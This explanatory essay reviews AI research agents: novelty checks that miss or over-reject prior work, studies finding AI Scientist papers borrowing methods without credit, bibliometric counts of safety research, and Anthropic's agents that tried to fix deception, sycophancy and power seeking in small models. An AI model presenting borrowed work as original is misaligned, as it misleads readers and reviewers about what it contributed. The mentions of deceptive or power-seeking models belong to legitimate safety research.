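The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana released in 2024, is an early example of an AI research agent. It generates ideas from a template that a user supplies. To check whether an idea is new, it queries Semantic Scholar and reads the details of up to ten results, including their abstracts. It can search up to ten times, so it compares each idea with at most 100 papers. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel, runs an experiment and writes a paper.

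An idea therefore counts as new when the search fails. For an idea that somebody has already published,

chance of a false claim of novelty = 1 − (chance of finding the paper × chance of recognising the match)

An agent that finds the earlier paper 60% of the time, and recognises the match in 90% of those cases, will call 46% of old ideas new. Even if it recognised every match, it would still call 40% of them new.

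In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the AI Scientist two ideas for reducing the energy use of recommendation software and let it generate ten more. It labelled all twelve novel, including training on small batches of data, which is a standard technique. It also labelled "e-fold cross-validation" novel, a way of testing a model that needs less computation. The system's manuscript didn't cite the existing papers with exactly that name. Semantic Scholar had those papers, so the fault was in the system's queries, the ranking or the system's judgement. The system's seven manuscripts had 34 references in total, only five of them from 2020 or later.

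This was a small test in one field. In earlier trials the system had sometimes labelled ideas as not novel, and some of the twelve may have been new to recommendation software.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for unacknowledged borrowing in 50 machine-written research documents. Ten were AI Scientist papers, and the rest were proposals from a system built by Si and colleagues. The experts found that 18 documents took all or much of their method from earlier papers without credit. Researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of the 50 documents), but some of those whose work was involved in the other cases could not be reached. One proposal described a "resonance graph" that matched what an existing paper called a weighted adjacency matrix.

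The experts were told to presume plagiarism, so they may have been too ready to see it, although the authors' confirmation guards against this. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show whether people borrow less.

To find out where automatic checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. The table shows how often two models detected the copying.

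| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The copy alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

If the models recognised originals equally well in the first two rows, Claude's searches found the original about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%. Searching therefore caused more of the failures than judging did.

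### Tests of agents in 2026

Newer models are better at recognising a match, but some of the checks built on them now reject too much. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing checks and one new one, ClaimNov. A model rewrote 95 recent conference papers in four ways each to produce 380 disguised copies. Each check compared a copy with a pool of up to 20 papers, once with the original in the pool and once without. The study also tested the checks on 400 machine-generated ideas that contained a contribution researchers later published, which a good check should let through. All the checks in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, except ARC, which matches words.

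| Check | Copies rejected, original in pool | Copies rejected, original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' original filter discarded only about 1% of proposals. With a newer judge and a small pool of similar papers, it rejected nearly everything. An agent that relied on this version would rarely repeat old work but would discard most of its good ideas.

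ClaimNov does better because it splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier claims of the same kind. It still often fails to identify the source of a borrowed contribution. When the team added one contribution from an earlier paper to each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov passed 91 of them but ranked the right source first for only 25. The same model wrote the copies and judged them, which may have made the task easier. Most importantly, the team supplied the papers, so the agents did not have to search for them.

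Results are much less encouraging when agents have to search for papers. *ScholarQuest* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol examined about 1,095 candidate papers per question and found 65% of the relevant ones. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a subject, and newer agents reached 25% in a retest, mostly by listing more papers. The questions differed, so these figures are not directly comparable.

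Agents can also find relevant papers and then rank them too low. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a piece of research. An ordinary retrieval program put 70% of these papers in its top 100 results. Two kinds of agent kept only 57% and 48% of those retrieved papers near the top of their own rankings and found almost none of the rest, so they ranked about 40% and 34% of all the relevant papers near the top.

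*INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 476 research problems with the solutions removed and asked for earlier work that would help. The best agent scored 0.284 on a scale where 1 means a perfect top-ten list. Agents more often found one useful paper than a broad set of them. When a new idea combines several older ones, an agent that has found only one source may credit it and present the rest of the idea as original.

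*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) warns that an agent's failure to look for information often looks like a weak idea, and tells graders to compare the agent's references with its search log. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 38% of 24 systems came with an account of how their developers verified novelty. It recommends stating which literature the agent searched and having someone independent check a sample.

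Another remedy is to reverse the agent's starting assumption. The system in *pAI/MSc* (2026) presumes that its central claim is already known and searches for proof that it is. This should reduce false claims of novelty, though a sceptical agent might also reject good ideas, as several of the checks in the table did. The search also can't cover papers the agent has no access to. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues, novelty is always relative to the literature that someone could read. A result may therefore stop counting as new when more papers become accessible.

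### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

The most prominent evidence that AI narrows research comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. Co-author James Evans also wrote the 2008 study of online access and citation. The team used a BERT classifier to find papers that used AI among 41.3 million OpenAlex papers in six natural sciences, dated 1980 to 2025. They trained the classifier on papers from AI journals and conferences, and it used only titles and abstracts. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

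Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who went on to lead projects did so 1.37 years earlier. To measure breadth, they turned papers into embeddings and calculated the diameter of the region that a random batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. They attribute the narrowing mainly to data, since AI is easiest to use where data are plentiful.

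The classifier's accuracy is hard to judge from its F1 score of 0.875, which was measured on 1,320 papers labelled by experts. If these were a purely random sample, only about ten would have used AI, too few for a precise score. If the sample had a larger share of AI papers than the whole collection, the classifier's precision would be lower across the collection than in the test. A false-positive rate of 0.25% would put about 100,000 papers that did not use AI among the 310,957 classified as using it.

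Random mistakes of this kind would make the two groups look more alike and hide some of the narrowing. But the method could also exaggerate the narrowing, because the classifier selects papers whose titles and abstracts contain terms such as "neural network", and the embeddings come from the same text. Papers on quite different subjects may therefore have closer embeddings because they share the vocabulary of AI. This is an inference from the method, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the 4.63% shared vocabulary explains.

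The career figures have a simpler weakness. The study classes scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with 50 papers would have a 39% chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 5% for a scientist with five papers. AI users still had an advantage when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. Higher citation counts also don't necessarily mean better work. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 46 fields, lists "unwarranted greater citations" and higher retraction rates among the possible problems with AI-based research.

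Other researchers expect the effect to vary. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites evidence from particular settings that AI can direct attention to less-explored areas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a model that illustrates a trade-off without measuring it. In the model, AI lets scientists run more studies but makes the studies' errors more alike, and knowledge is greatest when people and AI share the work.

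Most of the AI papers that Hao and colleagues studied used older machine learning to analyse data, so the results provide little evidence about agents that search literature. The team also left out computer science, where most alignment research appears.

### Where alignment research is filed

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, has no arXiv category of its own. Depending on its method, a paper may appear under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computation and language, or computers and society. Authors can list a paper in more than one category, but someone who follows only one category will miss part of the field. OpenAlex's topic filter doesn't reliably collect these papers either.

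Some alignment research never becomes a paper and appears only on forums such as LessWrong or on laboratories' own sites, which catalogues of papers mostly leave out. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a LessWrong post, calls counting papers a crude measure, partly because it sometimes misses valuable research in other forms. Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment research appears only on these sites.

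Even when a study published on the web also exists as a paper, software may not connect the two versions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's alignment blog. The arXiv version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), so a program that matches works by exact title would treat them as two studies.

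Jan Kirchner and colleagues tried to map this scattered literature in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They collected papers and forum posts and used software to look for subfields. They also found that a classifier trained on alignment articles could detect relevant articles missing from their collection. Such a classifier could help an agent search beyond the usual catalogues, but it would probably work best on articles written like those in the collection. It could miss work on the same problem written in the language of economics or control engineering.

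### How many papers are about AI safety?

Counts of alignment research usually cover AI safety, a broader field that includes alignment. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found no authoritative definition of AI safety, so it wrote one with analysts at its parent organisation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that CSET staff used the definition to label articles, revised it over several rounds, and provided the labels to train a classifier.

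A more recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as safety papers. The table compares its yearly shares with the ETO figures that Semafor reported in 2024 in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

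| Papers examined | Share about safety |
|---|---|
| ETO: all AI research | 2% |
| ETO: AI papers by American authors, 2017–2021 | 5% |
| Three conferences, 2019 | 0.3% |
| Three conferences, 2026 | 8.3% |

Both counts show fast growth, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports an especially big jump in 2023. But ETO's 5% is many times the conferences' 0.3%, although its period includes 2019. ETO looked far beyond three conferences, and the two counts probably also define the field differently. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* describes the field as research to "identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems". A paper on reducing a chatbot's factual errors fits that description. A narrower definition would put it in a separate class for truthfulness, and might also exclude work on fairness and on explaining models' decisions.

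Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers, including 40 on preventing AI systems from deceiving people or escaping control, 60 on factual errors, 50 on fairness and 50 on explaining models. Safety's share is 4% if only the first group counts as safety and 20% if all four do. A funder could use the first figure to argue that the field is neglected or the second to argue that it isn't.

Classification errors can also distort counts of safety papers, because such papers are rare. If 2,000 of 100,000 papers are about safety, a classifier with 80% recall finds 1,600 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the others, that adds 980 papers. The total of 2,580 is 29% too high, even though the classifier missed a fifth of the safety papers. Readers need both error rates to correct such a count. The conference count comes with a website that gives the model's reason for each decision, so readers can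 at least check a sample.

### Alignment arguments and arXiv's rule on position papers

Some alignment research consists of arguments about systems that don't exist yet. An author might argue, without any experiment, that a certain training method would teach an AI system to hide its aims. arXiv's moderators could well classify the paper as a position paper and, under the October 2025 rule, ask for proof that a peer-reviewed venue had accepted it.

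The rule probably affects these arguments more than it affects alignment experiments. Elazar and Antoniak's figures for the Computers and Society category are consistent with this, though that category covers much besides alignment. Apparently no one has counted the alignment papers that arXiv has turned away under the rule.

An author can still submit the argument to a conference that takes position papers, wait for a decision, and then post it. Review might improve the argument, and it keeps out essays that a language model wrote in minutes. But a delay of several months is a serious drawback in such a fast-moving field, and the author can post on a forum the same day. If more authors choose the forum, agents that search only catalogues of papers will find the experiments but miss the arguments about which experiments are worth doing, though agents that search the whole web could still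 find both.

### What laboratories report about their agents

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of agents doing alignment research. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents tried to fix ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Four "librarian" agents first searched the web, each covering a different area, and wrote a shared survey with instructions for reproducing each method they found. Five research agents then proposed and tested methods and shared their results.

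Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says that the research agents mostly "converged on methods favored in the research literature" and then improved them. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used some form of preference optimisation.

The survey seems to have helped. In a test on sycophancy, agents closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with the survey and 20.7% without it. Cutting off internet access made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, so the survey's apparent benefit could be luck. The test also doesn't show how complete the survey was. If the librarians had missed a better but obscure method, agents with the survey could still have beaten agents without it.

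Chen and colleagues also tried to make the agents less conventional. In two extra runs, an AI judge with web search blocked any proposal it did not rate as surprising enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The new methods matched or beat the old ones on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The judge was also one of the three models that scored novelty, which may have inflated the novelty gain.

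Ideas from experienced human safety researchers were no more original by this measure, scoring 36 and 41 on the same two faults, slightly below the agents' ordinary methods. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method had the same core mechanism. Both groups may be drawing on the same well-known papers, or there may be only a few good ways to solve these problems.

The other account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents that looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The agents soon settled on a few approaches when left to choose for themselves. When each started from a different research direction, they kept exploring more widely, progressed faster and got better final results.

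Chen and colleagues got a less hopeful result when they gave five agents five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. They measured diversity as

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of recent methods in each of eight families. Equal use of all eight gives 3 bits. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Both later fell to around 0.4 bits, which is what results if 92% of methods belong to one family and 8% to another. The agents could read each other's results in both studies, so sharing alone doesn't explain why variety lasted in one and not in the other.

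Wen and colleagues also compared ways for agents to find one another's results. Keyword search worked less well than copying all the findings into each agent's own workspace, where the agent could come across things it would not have known to search for. They observed this informally during development, with a small collection of recent results. If it also holds for published literature, agents would benefit from reading widely in a local library as well as using a search engine.

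### A narrow canon or a wider reading list

These results partly support the worry that agents will keep returning to the same few papers. Language models share preferences about which papers to cite, and both groups of Anthropic agents tended to concentrate on a few approaches. The agents also need a score to raise, so they can work only on faults that can already be measured. Hao and colleagues' explanation, that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plentiful data, suggests a similar risk for alignment. Agents may produce many fixes for sycophancy, which has good benchmarks, and few for dangers that nobody can yet test. This risk is an inference, since no study has tracked how alignment research changes as agents do more of it.

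Using a familiar method isn't necessarily a mistake. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely their agents explored and how well they performed, and the agents switched methods on some faults when another worked better. Convergence does more harm if the popular method has a flaw that the benchmarks don't reveal, because there will be few alternatives to fall back on.

The argument that agents could widen the field rests mostly on how much they can read. An agent can check a thousand candidate papers for one question, which no person has time to do for every idea, and it can read an uncited forum post from 2015 as easily as a famous paper. Most alignment writing is also free online, so paywalls are less of an obstacle than in medicine. But neither Anthropic account tests whether the agents found good work that people had overlooked, and the search tests suggest that agents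 often drop relevant papers they have already seen. For now, the claim that agents will draw attention to neglected alignment research is also an inference.
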